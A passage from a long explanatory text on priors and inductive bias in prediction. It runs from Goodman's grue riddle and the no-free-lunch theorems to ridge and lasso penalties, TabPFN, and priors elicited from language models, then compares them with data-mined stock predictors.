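We can partly fix this by setting the prior for a class of hypotheses instead of for the one that happened to fit. We ask what odds we would have given any rule linking a sporting result to share prices before knowing which one had the good record. The odds of 1 to 10,000 came from this method, which doesn't require knowing how many rules Koppett tried. But we have to decide how broad the class is, and two honest people could differ by a factor of ten or more. We also need to hear about failures, because if journals publish only the sporting rules that worked, we will overestimate how often such rules work and set the prior odds for the next one too high.

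### Goodman's "grue"

Some rival hypotheses fit the data equally well however much there is, so the choice between them depends entirely on the prior. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the most famous example in 1955, calling it the "new riddle of induction". Pick a future date, such as 1 January 2030. An object is "grue" if it is green and observed before that date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But the first emerald dug up in 2030 will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue.

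Until 2030, each new green emerald is equally probable under both hypotheses. The Bayes factor is therefore 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds however many emeralds are observed. The contractor who doubles his prices from the ninth customer onwards raises the same problem, because his first eight bills would be the same if he never raised his prices.

Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue". People have used "green" in many successful predictions, and almost nobody has used "grue", so we should prefer predictions that use "green". This describes our habits accurately, but it isn't obvious why a word's history should be evidence about emeralds. Entrenchment also puts new scientific terms at a disadvantage, because they have no history of successful predictions. Scorzato (2025) argues in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*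 that ruling out "grue" alone is not enough, because the riddle is about how to choose between scientific models in general.

Goodman argued that simplicity depends on our language, in reply to the common view that "all emeralds are green" is simpler because it doesn't mention a date. Suppose some people grow up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue if someone observes the object before 2030 and green otherwise. To explain "green" to them, we would have to say "grue if observed before 2030, and bleen otherwise", so in their language our hypothesis is the one that mentions a date.

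*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the example of a programming language that has no multiplication but has a built-in function F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy. We can still multiply in this language with a few extra steps, because F(x, y) − F(x, 0) − F(0, y) equals 2xy. If a prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra binary digit in its description, a fixed number of extra digits changes the odds by a fixed factor. Enough evidence can overcome any fixed factor, so the choice of language matters less for most questions.

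No evidence can distinguish "grue" from "green" until the date arrives. *Law without law* (2017) uses a prior of that kind and has this problem. Its theorem guarantees that a regularity will probably continue once the record is long enough, but it doesn't give a length that is enough to rule out a later switch.

A prior can make a change on any particular day unlikely by spreading its probability over many days. If we allow a 1% chance that emeralds will turn blue on some day in the next 10,000, and every day is equally likely, the chance that they will turn blue tomorrow is one in a million. But someone who thinks in terms of "grue" could make the same calculation and conclude that emeralds will almost certainly stay grue.

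*The Problem Of Grue Isn't* (2015) calls this a false problem. It argues that we expect emeralds to stay green because we understand what makes them green, and that won't change on the chosen date. A hypothesis like "grue", but with red in place of blue, would be correct for an autumn leaf if we chose the right date. This explains how people decide in practice and supports using domain priors. It doesn't fully answer Goodman, because we learned what makes emeralds green and leaves turn red from past observations. To apply that knowledge in 2030, we have to assume that the causes will still work the same way.

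## How are assumptions built into a learning algorithm?

Engineers build assumptions into a learning algorithm through the penalties it puts on large weights, the features they give it, the form of its model and the examples they train it on. They can choose which assumptions to make, but they must make some, because training data alone never determine the right prediction for a new case.

### Can an algorithm do without assumptions?

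In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave a formal definition of inductive bias, which he called "bias". *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), a review article, credits him with proving that an algorithm without bias can't do better than memorise its examples.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the problem with bowls of oatmeal. In a smaller version of the example, a bowl is either hot or cold, and either bright or dull. Someone has tried a bright hot bowl and a dull hot bowl and found both tasty, but has never tried a cold one. Four rules fit this experience, because each of the two kinds of cold bowl may be tasty or not. The table shows how many errors three ways of predicting would make on the cold bowls under each rule.

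| Cold bowls that are really tasty | Predict that both are tasty | Predict that neither is | Predict that only the bright one is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Bright only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dull only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Neither | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the four rules are equally probable, every way of predicting is wrong half the time. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version of this, one of the results that people now call the no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose there are finitely many possible examples and a true rule that labels each one 0 or 1. Let d be the training set, and let A be any algorithm that uses d to predict the labels of the other examples. If all the rules that agree with d are equally probable, then

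$$E[\text{error rate of } A \text{ outside } d \mid d]=\tfrac{1}{2}\quad\text{for every } A$$

The proof is that exactly half of the remaining rules give any unseen example the label 1, so either prediction is wrong under half of them.

The result depends on counting each prediction as either right or wrong. Wolpert points out that it fails for squared error. Predicting 0.5 for every cold bowl gives a squared error of 0.25, while predicting 0 or 1 gives 0.5 on average. Hedging is therefore better than guessing even without assumptions, but it doesn't help anyone identify which bowls are tasty.

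The theorem also applies to methods for choosing between algorithms. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) describes two hypothetical scientists, one who picks the algorithm with the best cross-validation score and another who picks the one with the worst. Averaged over all possible rules, their performance on unseen examples is the same.

Few people would hire the scientist who picks the worst, so something must be wrong with averaging equally over all rules. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that treating all rules as equally probable amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since each unseen label is then a coin toss whatever the data were. Wolpert replies that he doesn't advocate this assumption and uses it only as a mathematical tool. He adds that rejecting it isn't enough to justify a favourite algorithm, because one must also argue that real problems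 suit that algorithm.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has to justify his uniform average before anyone needs to refute it. They accept the weaker claim, which needs no average, that any algorithm that works from data alone will fail in some situation where another would succeed. They also observe that many standard methods use both data and a model supplied by the user, such as "a fixed charge plus an hourly rate". Theory can show that such a method makes good use of the model, but not that the model is right.

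Held-out tests still provide evidence despite the theorem. If labels were coin tosses, a rule would have less than a 1 in 10³⁵ chance of scoring at least 70% on 1,000 held-out rows. Anyone who thought it even slightly possible that the world is learnable should therefore believe it is after seeing such a score.

### A general preference for simple patterns

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that one very general assumption, that simple patterns are more probable, suits a wide range of real problems. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Random labels can almost never be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues showed that real labels often can be, by training small neural networks on real tables of data and using the predictions to compress the labels.

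They then turned tables about airline delays, advertising clicks and other subjects into images, with one pixel per feature, and gave them to a network built for photographs. It predicted well, even though neighbouring pixels had no special relation to each other. They also measured the probability that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, assigned to number sequences such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which is i × (i + 2) for i = 0, 1, 2, 3. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence got longer. Even untrained networks with random weights favoured repetitive sequences.

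A preference for simplicity gives a guarantee if there are enough data. Suppose a rule takes K binary digits to describe, and we give it a prior probability of about 2^(−K). For n independent examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{true error rate}\;\le\;\text{training error rate}+\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A rule of 10 digits is one of about 1,000 equally simple rules. With 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the last term is 2.2 percentage points, so the rule will do almost as well on new cases as it did in training. With 22 examples, the term is 47 points. The Super Bowl rule was wrong in 2 of its first 22 years, and even if we count it as a 10-digit rule, the guarantee allows a true error rate of up to 57%.

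Goldblum and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that testing many models does little harm. They find that if someone uses 20,000 validation rows to pick the best of 100 million models, there is a 99% probability that its error on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its validation error. But this assumes that the list of models was fixed in advance, whereas Dwork and colleagues' simulated analyst used earlier held-out scores to build a model.

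Wolpert regards arguments of this kind as consistent with his theorem because they assume a particular prior. Goldblum and colleagues think the theorem should play no part in decisions about real models. But both accept that a prior is necessary, and Goldblum and colleagues have evidence that the prior these arguments assume has suited many datasets so far.

A preference for simplicity mostly excludes elaborate coincidences. The football rule is simple, and so is using green to identify cows.

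Engineers can impose simplicity strictly, for example by allowing only straight lines, but then no amount of data will reveal a curve. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends what he calls a soft inductive bias, which keeps complicated patterns possible but makes them costly. His main example is a polynomial in x, with weight w_j on the j-th power, that minimises

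$$\text{misfit to the data}+\sum_j \gamma^{\,j}\,w_j^2,\qquad \gamma>1$$

With γ = 2, the penalty for a weight of 1 is 2 on x and 512 on its ninth power, so the fit will use high powers only if they greatly reduce the misfit. Leinweber's ninth-degree polynomial, which predicted a share index of minus 64,311, had no such penalty. Wilson compared a quadratic, an ordinary degree-15 polynomial and a penalised degree-15 polynomial on three problems of varying complexity. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others at every sample size. He argues that the success of very large neural networks comes largely from soft preferences of this kind, including some that nobody wrote down as a penalty.

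### How a penalty expresses a prior

Many penalties are equivalent to a prior on the weights. Suppose the target in row i is a weighted sum of the features plus normally distributed noise with variance σ²:

$$y_i=\sum_j w_j x_{ij}+\varepsilon_i$$

The probability of the data for a given set of weights is then proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i\big(y_i-\sum_j w_jx_{ij}\big)^2\Big)$$

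Now suppose that, before seeing the data, we expect each weight to be near zero, with a normal (Gaussian) distribution of variance τ². Its density is proportional to exp(−w_j²/2τ²). By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of the weights is proportional to the product of these expressions. To find the most probable weights, take the logarithm of the product and multiply it by −2σ². The weights that maximise the product are the ones that minimise

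$$\sum_i\Big(y_i-\sum_j w_jx_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j w_j^2,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

This is ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared weights to the squared error. A stronger belief that the weights are small means a smaller τ² and a larger penalty. Only the error term grows as rows are added, so a large enough dataset overrides the prior.

The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and longer tails than the normal, with a density proportional to exp(−|w_j|/b). The same steps turn it into the lasso penalty, λ∑|w_j|, with λ = 2σ²/b.

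The two penalties treat small weights differently. If the features are uncorrelated and scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of 1, we can solve for each weight separately. Let c_j be the weight that feature j would get with no penalty. Then

$$w_j^{\text{ridge}}=\frac{n}{n+\lambda}\,c_j,\qquad w_j^{\text{lasso}}=\operatorname{sign}(c_j)\,\max\!\Big(|c_j|-\frac{\lambda}{2n},\,0\Big)$$

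Ridge multiplies every weight by the same fraction, so none becomes exactly zero. The lasso shrinks every weight toward zero by the same amount, so weights smaller than that amount become zero. It produces these zeros because it picks the single most probable set of weights. Averaging over the whole posterior would give those features small but nonzero weights.

### One real feature and 50 useless ones

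Suppose we have 100 rows and 51 uncorrelated features. One has a true weight of 0.5, the other 50 have no relation to the target, and the noise has a variance of 1. With no penalty, each useless feature gets a random weight with a standard deviation of 1/√100, or 0.1. The largest of these 50 weights will typically be about 0.25 in magnitude.

We can compare ridge and the lasso with a prior that assumes most features are useless. Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Alignment with Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, work out the best predictions when exactly k of the features matter and the squared weights add up to v² on average. The weight on feature j is

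$$w_j=\frac{nv^2}{nv^2+k\sigma^2}\;q_j\,c_j$$

q_j is the posterior probability that feature j is one of the k features that matter. In the table below, the sparse prior uses k = 1 and v² = 0.25, ridge uses its best possible penalty (λ = 204), and the lasso uses λ = 40. The last column gives the average squared error on new data, excluding unavoidable noise. The weights are for a sample in which the real feature's unpenalised weight happens to equal its true value.

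| Method | Weight on the real feature | Weight on the luckiest useless feature | Typical total size of all 50 useless weights | Extra error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.50 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.51 |
| Ridge | 0.16 | 0.08 | 1.3 | 0.17 |
| Lasso | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Sparse prior | 0.48 | 0.00003 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

Ignoring all 51 features would give an extra error of 0.25, which is less than the model with no penalty gives. That model's weights on the useless features add up to eight times its weight on the real one. Ridge reduces the error but leaves this ratio unchanged. The lasso removes all but two or three of the useless features, but it also shrinks the real feature's weight to 0.30. The sparse prior avoids most of this shrinkage because the real feature is about 8,000 times as likely to be the one that matters as the useless feature that fits best by chance.

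These results favour the lasso and the sparse prior because their assumption is true in this example. If all 51 features instead matter slightly, with a weight of 0.07 each, they together carry as much information as the single real feature did. Ridge then still has an extra error of 0.17, but the lasso's rises to 0.24, and no choice of λ gets it below about 0.23.

A sparse prior can also pick the wrong feature. If the one real weight were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the lasso would remove it half the time. Under the same sparse prior, the useless feature that fit the data best by chance would typically be about three times as probable as the real feature.

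We rarely know how many features matter. The horseshoe prior, which Carlos Carvalho, Nicholas Polson and James Scott proposed in 2009, leaves this open. It gives each weight a normal distribution whose standard deviation is τs_j. The factor τ is common to all features, and s_j is specific to feature j and comes from a half-Cauchy distribution, which favours small values but makes very large ones fairly common. As a result, each feature loses a fraction of its unpenalised weight equal to

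$$\kappa_j=\frac{1}{1+n\tau^2s_j^2/\sigma^2}$$

If nτ² = σ², the prior distribution of the fraction of its weight that a feature loses is U-shaped, like a horseshoe. The feature has a 41% chance of losing either less than a tenth or more than nine-tenths of its weight. Lowering τ makes heavy losses more likely for all features, but one with strong evidence can still keep most of its weight.

On the contractor's invoices, ridge divides the weight equally between hours and letters. The lasso penalty is the same however we divide the weight, so it doesn't favor hours either. To shift the weight toward hours, someone has to penalize letters more, which requires knowing what the columns mean.

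### Features, model form and invariances

The choice of features is often the strongest assumption. If the householder never records surnames, no algorithm can learn the surname rule, which has the same effect as giving that rule a prior probability of zero. But leaving out a feature can also make a true rule impossible to learn. If the contractor charges by distance and the table has no column for distance, more invoices won't help the algorithm learn this. In *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) warned that a program with a fixed language for describing concepts may be unable to express the right one, and they suggested a method for extending the language automatically.

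The form of the model excludes patterns in the same way. A straight line can't describe how a café terrace fills up as the weather warms and then stays full. Networks for photographs often use a stricter form, convolution, which applies one small set of weights at every position in the image. A layer that connects every pixel of a 200 by 200 image to every point of an equally large output has 1.6 billion weights, while a convolution with a 3 by 3 window has nine. Convolution builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels matter most and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

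The assumption about position is an invariance, which means that a particular change to the input shouldn't affect the answer. Moving a cow to the left in an image doesn't change what animal it is, and rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy. Engineers can build invariances into the model's form or add shifted and rotated copies of the examples to the training data. Wilson describes a 2021 method that adds a preference for an invariance without requiring it. This method worked as well as a strict rule on molecules, where the invariance is exact, and much better where the invariance was only approximate or absent.

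Building a strict rule into a model doesn't always produce the intended invariance. Wilson cites a 2023 finding that trained vision transformers, which have no built-in rule about position, can respond more consistently to shifted images than convolutional networks. Convolutional networks lose some of their consistency when they reduce an image's resolution.

### TabPFN and artificial tables

Engineers can also express a prior as a program that generates training data. TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues published in 2023, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It was trained on artificial tables to make predictions from real ones. According to *FTFM* (Grabocka, 2026), TabPFN was the first model of its kind to beat carefully tuned ensembles of decision trees, the previous standard, on benchmarks of small tables.

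The training works as follows:

1. A program invents a small world at random. It creates some variables, decides which of them affect which others, picks a formula for each effect and adds noise. The prior favours worlds with simple structures.
2. The program generates rows from this world and chooses one variable as the target and others as features.
3. It hides the target in some of the rows. The network receives the whole table and predicts the hidden values.
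4. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error, and then starts again with a new world.

After training the network on millions of such tables, the developers fix its weights. To use it on a real problem, someone gives it a table in which only some rows have known targets. The network predicts the missing targets in a single pass, with no further training.

This procedure approximates the result of Bayes' theorem without calculating a Bayes factor. If the hidden label is "yes" in 70% of the artificial tables whose visible part exactly matches our table, the prediction with the lowest average error is a 70% probability of "yes". Weighting every possible world by its posterior probability would give the same answer. A perfectly trained network would therefore give the Bayesian answer for the prior that the program defines, and a real network approximates it.

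By 2026 there were many such models. Grabocka's model has 121.6 million weights and took about 2,400 GPU hours to train, first on artificial tables and then on an equal mix of artificial and real ones. He compares it with TabPFN-3, which accepts up to a million training rows, and with TabFM, which has 1.64 billion weights. These models lead the usual benchmarks but had not led on BeyondArena, where some tables have rows from different periods or groups.

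In *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models*, Türkmen, Kaya and colleagues (2026) examined how much the choice of artificial worlds matters. They trained the same small network with 11 priors, using 250,000 tables from each, and tested it on 16 real classification problems. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Networks trained with the nine artificial priors had average scores between 0.833 and 0.866, and none of these priors was best by every measure.

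The other two priors used real tables. The network scored 0.781 when it always predicted the column that the table's owners had chosen as the target, but 0.844 when the program picked the target column at random. Türkmen and colleagues think the random choice helped because it turned each table into many different problems. The artificial tables also didn't need to look much like real ones, since one prior scored 0.846 even though its tables were among the least realistic, judging by summary statistics. The experiment used one small network and tables with at most 16 features, so the choice of prior may matter more for wider tables.

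### Adding useless columns to a table

Zhao and colleagues tested how much useless columns worsen these models' predictions. For each original column in 42 real tables, they added as many as seven useless ones, which they made by copying the original columns and shuffling the copies' rows. With the largest number of added columns, TabPFN v2's R², the share of the target's variation that it accounts for, fell by a median of 0.0014. For TabDPT, a model trained on real tables, the median fall was 0.071, about 50 times as large.

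TabDPT and TabPFN v2 differ both in their priors and in how they process tables. TabDPT condenses each row into a single unit, while TabPFN v2 keeps a separate unit for every cell (or small group of cells) and compares units along both rows and columns. To separate the effect of design from that of the prior, Zhao and colleagues built a small network of each design and trained both on the same artificial tables. The tables had 10 or 20 features, of which one, half or all mattered. They could calculate the exact Bayesian prediction for these tables, so they measured how far each network's predictions were from it, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1.

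When only one feature mattered, the row-based network was further from the Bayesian prediction by 0.34 with 10 features and by 0.63 with 20. When all features mattered, the difference almost disappeared. The formula for the sparse prior explains this pattern. If every feature matters, q_j is always 1 and the network only has to shrink all weights by the same fraction, as ridge does. If few matter, it has to work out a different q_j for each column of each new table, which is easier if it keeps the columns separate. Training a network on sparse tables may therefore not make it behave as if it had a sparse prior.

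The columns added in these tests were unrelated to the target, but a shortcut is correlated with the target in the table the model receives, so a network that is good at ignoring useless columns will still use it.

TabPFN also can't use a feature's name to rule it out as absurd. Grabocka notes that models of this type discard the column headings, so TabPFN would have no basis for favouring hours over letters in the contractor's invoices. Some rival systems use the headings by converting the table to text for a language model, but they haven't matched the specialised models on standard benchmarks.

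## When does domain knowledge improve predictions, and when does it mislead?

Domain knowledge improves predictions most when data are scarce and the knowledge is about as accurate as the forecaster thinks it is. Someone who is too sure of a wrong assumption can predict worse than someone who assumes nothing. In the tests so far, a broad idea of which features could matter has improved predictions more than detailed theories about them.

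### How wrong can a prior be and still help?

Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, study priors written by large language models (LLMs), but they begin with a condition that applies equally to human experts. In their setup, an expert guesses the weight on one feature in a regression before seeing the data, and her guess is wrong by δ. Her prior is a normal distribution around that guess, and its standard deviation, τ, expresses her uncertainty. There are n observations with noise variance σ², and the features are uncorrelated and scaled to variance 1.

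Without a prior, we would use the estimate from the data alone, which is right on average and has a variance of σ²/n. With the prior, Bayes' theorem gives a weighted average of the expert's guess and the data's estimate. The fraction of the weight that goes to her guess is

$$\kappa=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+n\tau^2}$$

Her error pulls the result away from the truth by κδ, but the noise in the data now counts for only 1 − κ as much as before. The average squared error is therefore

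$$\kappa^2\delta^2+(1-\kappa)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Setting this to be no larger than σ²/n and simplifying gives the condition for the prior to be at least as good as none:

$$n\,(\delta^2-2\tau^2)\le\sigma^2$$

If σ = 1, τ = 0.1 and the guess is wrong by 0.2, the bracket is 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02, so the prior helps until there are 50 observations. If the guess is wrong by 0.5, the bracket is 0.23, and the prior helps only up to four observations. If the guess is wrong by less than about 0.14, the bracket is negative, and the prior helps for any number of observations.

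The table shows the average squared error in the weight. In the last column, the expert makes the same bad guess as in the previous column, but she admits how unsure she is.

| Observations | No prior | Wrong by 0.2, τ = 0.1 | Wrong by 0.5, τ = 0.1 | Wrong by 0.5, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.037 | 0.232 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.034 | 0.207 | 0.071 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.113 | 0.019 |
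| 200 | 0.0050 | 0.0067 | 0.030 | 0.0049 |

With ten observations, the overconfident expert doubles the error, while the expert who makes the same guess but admits her uncertainty reduces it by more than a quarter. For any δ, the error is lowest when τ equals the size of δ. So most of the harm comes from overconfidence, and a poor guess still helps a little if it is given a realistic spread. If an expert's errors follow the distribution she states, her guess will be close enough to help at every sample size about 84% of the time.

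However, it is easy to do better than having no prior. Ridge regression shrinks every weight towards zero and needs no expert. Zou and Liu show that if the expert's prior has the same spread as ridge regression's, the expert's is better exactly when her guess is closer to the true weight than zero is. If the true weight is 0.3, for example, a guess of 0.5 is better than zero, but a guess of 0.7 is worse.

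If a feature has no relation to the target, its true weight is zero, so zero is the best guess. An expert can contribute a prior with a very small spread around zero when she knows that the feature is irrelevant, like the letters in the surnames of the contractor's customers.

### Asking a language model for a prior

Interviewing experts about every feature takes a lot of time, so several groups have asked language models instead. *LMPriors* (Choi, Cundy and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a program that finds a relation between people's commuting times and their favourite colours. A person would dismiss this at once, but most learning algorithms can't because they ignore column names.

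Choi and colleagues gave GPT-3 the name and a short description of each feature and asked whether the feature would help predict the target. They dropped any feature for which GPT-3's probability of "yes" fell below a threshold. To test the method, they mixed the columns of two unrelated tables, such as house prices and wine quality, and checked whether GPT-3 could pick out the ones that belonged. It separated the columns perfectly in three of four mixtures, and in the fourth it kept a few columns from the other table that were still relevant to the target. On a mixture of breast-cancer and wine data, a neural network that chose features from the numbers alone selected more of the wine columns than GPT-3 did.

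This test was fairly easy because wine and tumours are hard to confuse. The method also cannot recover a feature that the language model wrongly drops, no matter how much data is available.

*AutoElicit* (2024) prompts a language model to act as a domain expert and give a prior probability distribution for each weight in a predictive model. It repeats the request in many different wordings, mixes the answers, and combines the resulting priors with the data using ordinary Bayesian inference. A human expert can also add advice in plain language, which the language model uses to adjust its distributions. The paper reports better predictions when there are few labelled examples, including a large improvement in predicting urinary tract infections from a private dataset.

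Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, build priors from a language model's next-word probabilities instead of asking it for numbers. They give the model an unfinished sentence, such as "The impact of age on the risk of a stroke is", and look at the probabilities it assigns to "positive" and "negative" as the next word. If these are 60% and 20%, the score is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.2, or about 1.1. They repeat this with several wordings, then use the average score as the centre of the prior for that feature's weight and the standard deviation of the scores as its spread.

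To test the method on a problem that more data of the same kind wouldn't solve, they removed certain groups from the training rows of 15 tables, then evaluated the models on the full population. Compared with a standard prior centred on zero, their prior improved predictions on 13 of the 15 tables and recovered an average of 42% of the accuracy lost by training on unrepresentative rows. One of the 15 was an unpublished table of 508 patients with head and neck cancer. Domain knowledge can therefore help with shortcuts as well as coincidences, because it may cover cases that the training data leave out.

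These priors can mislead in two ways. A strong preference for the word "positive" reflects the model's confidence in the direction of an effect, not the size of the effect. A person can be certain that a garden raises the price of a house without knowing by how much. The different wordings may also agree because they all produce the same mistake.

### Hiding the names

Zou and Liu tested whether priors like these help. They were concerned that researchers often build test problems to match what an expert would say, and that a language model might have memorized the answers for the standard tables, which appear in hundreds of tutorials. They asked two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for a guess and a spread for each weight. The prompt described the target and features but contained no data.

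The table below gives the root mean squared error on new data after training on only 20 rows. The baseline for each problem is the best of several priors centred on zero. In the first problem, the correlations between features are real, but Zou and Liu chose the true weights themselves, setting them close to the weights that fit the real data.

| Problem | Best prior centred on zero | Language model's prior | Change in error |
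|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices, part artificial | 0.714 | 0.691 | −3.2% |
| Diabetes | 0.852 | 0.846 | −0.8% |
| New York house prices, 2026 | 1.074 | 1.011 | −5.8% |
| California house prices, real | 1.726 | 2.162 | +25% |

The last result depends on a few extreme test cases. The language model's prior gave the lowest error on test cases within the range of the training data. Someone who cares about typical houses would therefore choose a different prior from someone who wants to avoid huge errors.

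The earlier gains came from the features' names. When Zou and Liu replaced the names with labels like "feature_1", Claude gave the same prior every time, centred on zero with a spread of 1, and Gemini's guesses were zero or close to it. When they told the model not to answer zero, it got the signs right about half the time, which is no better than chance.

But a model could use the names to recall a published result instead of reasoning about houses. The New York problem partly tests for this, because its 1,434 homes were sold between 20 May and 30 June 2026, after the models' training data ended, so the model can't have memorised those sales. The model's prior still reduced the error by 5.8% with 20 training rows. The gain shrank to 2.2% with 50 rows and disappeared with 100, as we'd expect for a roughly correct prior. Gemini may still have learned from older sales that larger homes cost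 more, but that would be legitimate domain knowledge.

A prior based on column descriptions can make predictions worse when those descriptions are wrong. Zou and Liu gave the New York columns neutral names and attached the true descriptions to the wrong columns, in 20 arrangements. The model's guesses followed the descriptions in every arrangement. With one prior based on the swapped descriptions, the error was 10% higher than with a simple prior centred on zero.

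The most encouraging result on avoiding coincidental correlations came from three problems that Zou and Liu generated from formulas, such as the one for pressure loss along a pipe. They described each setting to Gemini without giving the formula and included some irrelevant features. Gemini guessed the correct sign for every relevant feature's weight and exactly zero for every irrelevant one. Its guesses about the sizes of the relevant features' weights were much less accurate.

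### Twenty answers with the same mistake

Averaging several answers from language models barely improved their predictions, because the answers had nearly the same errors. The errors had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, different wordings and models from two companies.

If K answers have errors of equal size, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then averaging the answers multiplies the squared error by

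$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}$$

With ρ = 0.95 and K = 20, averaging the answers reduces the squared error by 4.75%. Averaging 20 independent answers would reduce it by 95%. In Zou and Liu's experiment, the average of 20 answers was no closer to the truth than a single answer.

Much of the shared error came from misunderstanding what a regression weight means. The weight on bathrooms is the difference an extra bathroom makes to the price when floor area and everything else stay the same. Houses with more bathrooms also tend to be larger, so the overall association between bathrooms and price is much stronger than the weight. The language models tended to report the overall association, which counts the effect of size twice. This mistake accounted for 97% of the squared error in their guesses for the California problem. Telling Gemini to hold the other features fixed hardly helped.

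The more serious danger is treating such answers as independent evidence. Each extra answer then narrows the combined prior without making it more accurate. On the diabetes problem, intervals that should have contained 90% of the true weights contained 76% when Zou and Liu used one answer and 10% when they combined 20. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues use the agreement between wordings to set their spread, which may be misleading for the same reason, although Zou and Liu didn't test that method. Human experts who learned from the same textbooks probably share errors too.

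### Limiting the damage

The language models' stated uncertainty was unreliable. Their 95% intervals contained between 10% and 100% of the true weights, depending on the problem. Wrong guesses are harmful when the model is overconfident in them, so Zou and Liu tried two ways of correcting the overconfidence.

One method keeps the language model's guesses but ignores its stated spread, and instead uses the spread that makes the observed data most probable. If the data are far from what the guesses predict, this spread is wide and the guesses count for less. Zou and Liu tested the method with useless guesses by creating problems whose true weights were random. Compared with a prior centred on zero, the language model's prior raised the average log-loss, a penalty for giving low probabilities to what actually happens, by 0.095. Choosing the spread from the data reduced the increase to 0.023.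 This was a hard comparison because the prior centred on zero suited these random weights very well.

The other remedy, a mixture, lowered the harm to 0.010. It combines the language model's prior with a cautious prior centred on zero, and weights each by how well it predicts the observed data. If the two start with equal weights and the data are nine times as probable under the cautious prior, the language model's prior ends up with a weight of 10%. In the random-weights problems, the evidence was much weaker, and the language model's prior kept slightly more than half the weight even though it was useless.

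Zou and Liu also tested the priors on 18 outside problems, which they selected by a rule fixed in advance. With 20 training rows, the language model's guesses reduced the error on six problems, by 1.7% to 7.4%. They made little difference on eight and increased the error on four, by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four problems used artificial data unrelated to their descriptions, so sensible guesses based on the descriptions could only mislead.

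A rule that used either all of a prior or none of it accepted two of the four harmful priors, and its error was as much as 13.9% above that of the best choice. The mixture's error was at most 7.5% above. The mixture is therefore preferable when it isn't known whether a prior is good, because it avoids most of the harm of a bad prior, though it loses some of the benefit of a good one.

Most of these experiments used the smaller Google model, and no table had more than ten features. Tables that small contain few chance correlations for domain knowledge to rule out. Knowing which weights are zero might help much more in a table with 1,000 columns, as it did in the artificial example with one real feature and 50 useless ones.

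### Do theories find better stock predictors than brute search?

Finance offers a large test of domain knowledge because economists have published hundreds of stock predictors, along with reasons for believing them. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) compared 173 of these with predictors that a computer found by searching company accounts.

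They started with 242 quantities, nearly all from companies' annual accounts, such as inventories and long-term debt. They formed ratios by dividing one quantity by another, or by dividing a quantity's yearly change by the previous year's value of another. After removing duplicates, they had 29,315 ratios. Each ratio defines a trading strategy that sorts companies by that ratio every June, buys the tenth of companies at one end and bets against the tenth at the other.

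For each published predictor, they then did the following:

1. Take the period that the original paper studied.
2. Keep every accounting ratio whose strategy had a t-statistic above 2 in that period, in either direction. About 6,000 passed.
3. Rescale the published strategy and the mined ones so that each earned an average of 1% a month in that period.
4. Compare what they earned afterwards.

The published predictors later earned an average of 0.53% a month and the mined ratios 0.51%, so peer review added 0.02 percentage points a month. Both groups kept about half of their earlier return.

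The computer search also found many of the same ideas. Using only data from 1963 to 1980, Chen and colleagues listed the 20 quantities with the strongest results. All of them fit themes in the academic literature, such as the poor returns of companies that invest heavily or issue a lot of shares. Economists published some of these findings in the 1990s and 2000s.

Famous predictors didn't do much better than the rest. The best known is probably the ratio of a company's book value to its market value, which has a large body of theory behind it. Chen and colleagues found 163 data-mined ratios with similar returns and t-statistics between 1963 and 1990. From 1991 onwards, trading on those ratios earned an average of 0.65% a month, compared with 0.61% for book-to-market. Momentum, the tendency of stocks that have recently risen to keep rising, did beat its mined counterparts, by 0.72% to 0.52%.

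### Why company accounts differ from football results

Chen and colleagues had already used domain knowledge when they decided to search company accounts, so these results don't show that data mining works without any prior. Accountants record inventories and debts because these affect what a company is worth. A ratio of two such numbers usually reflects something about the company's growth or financing, even if a computer picked it.

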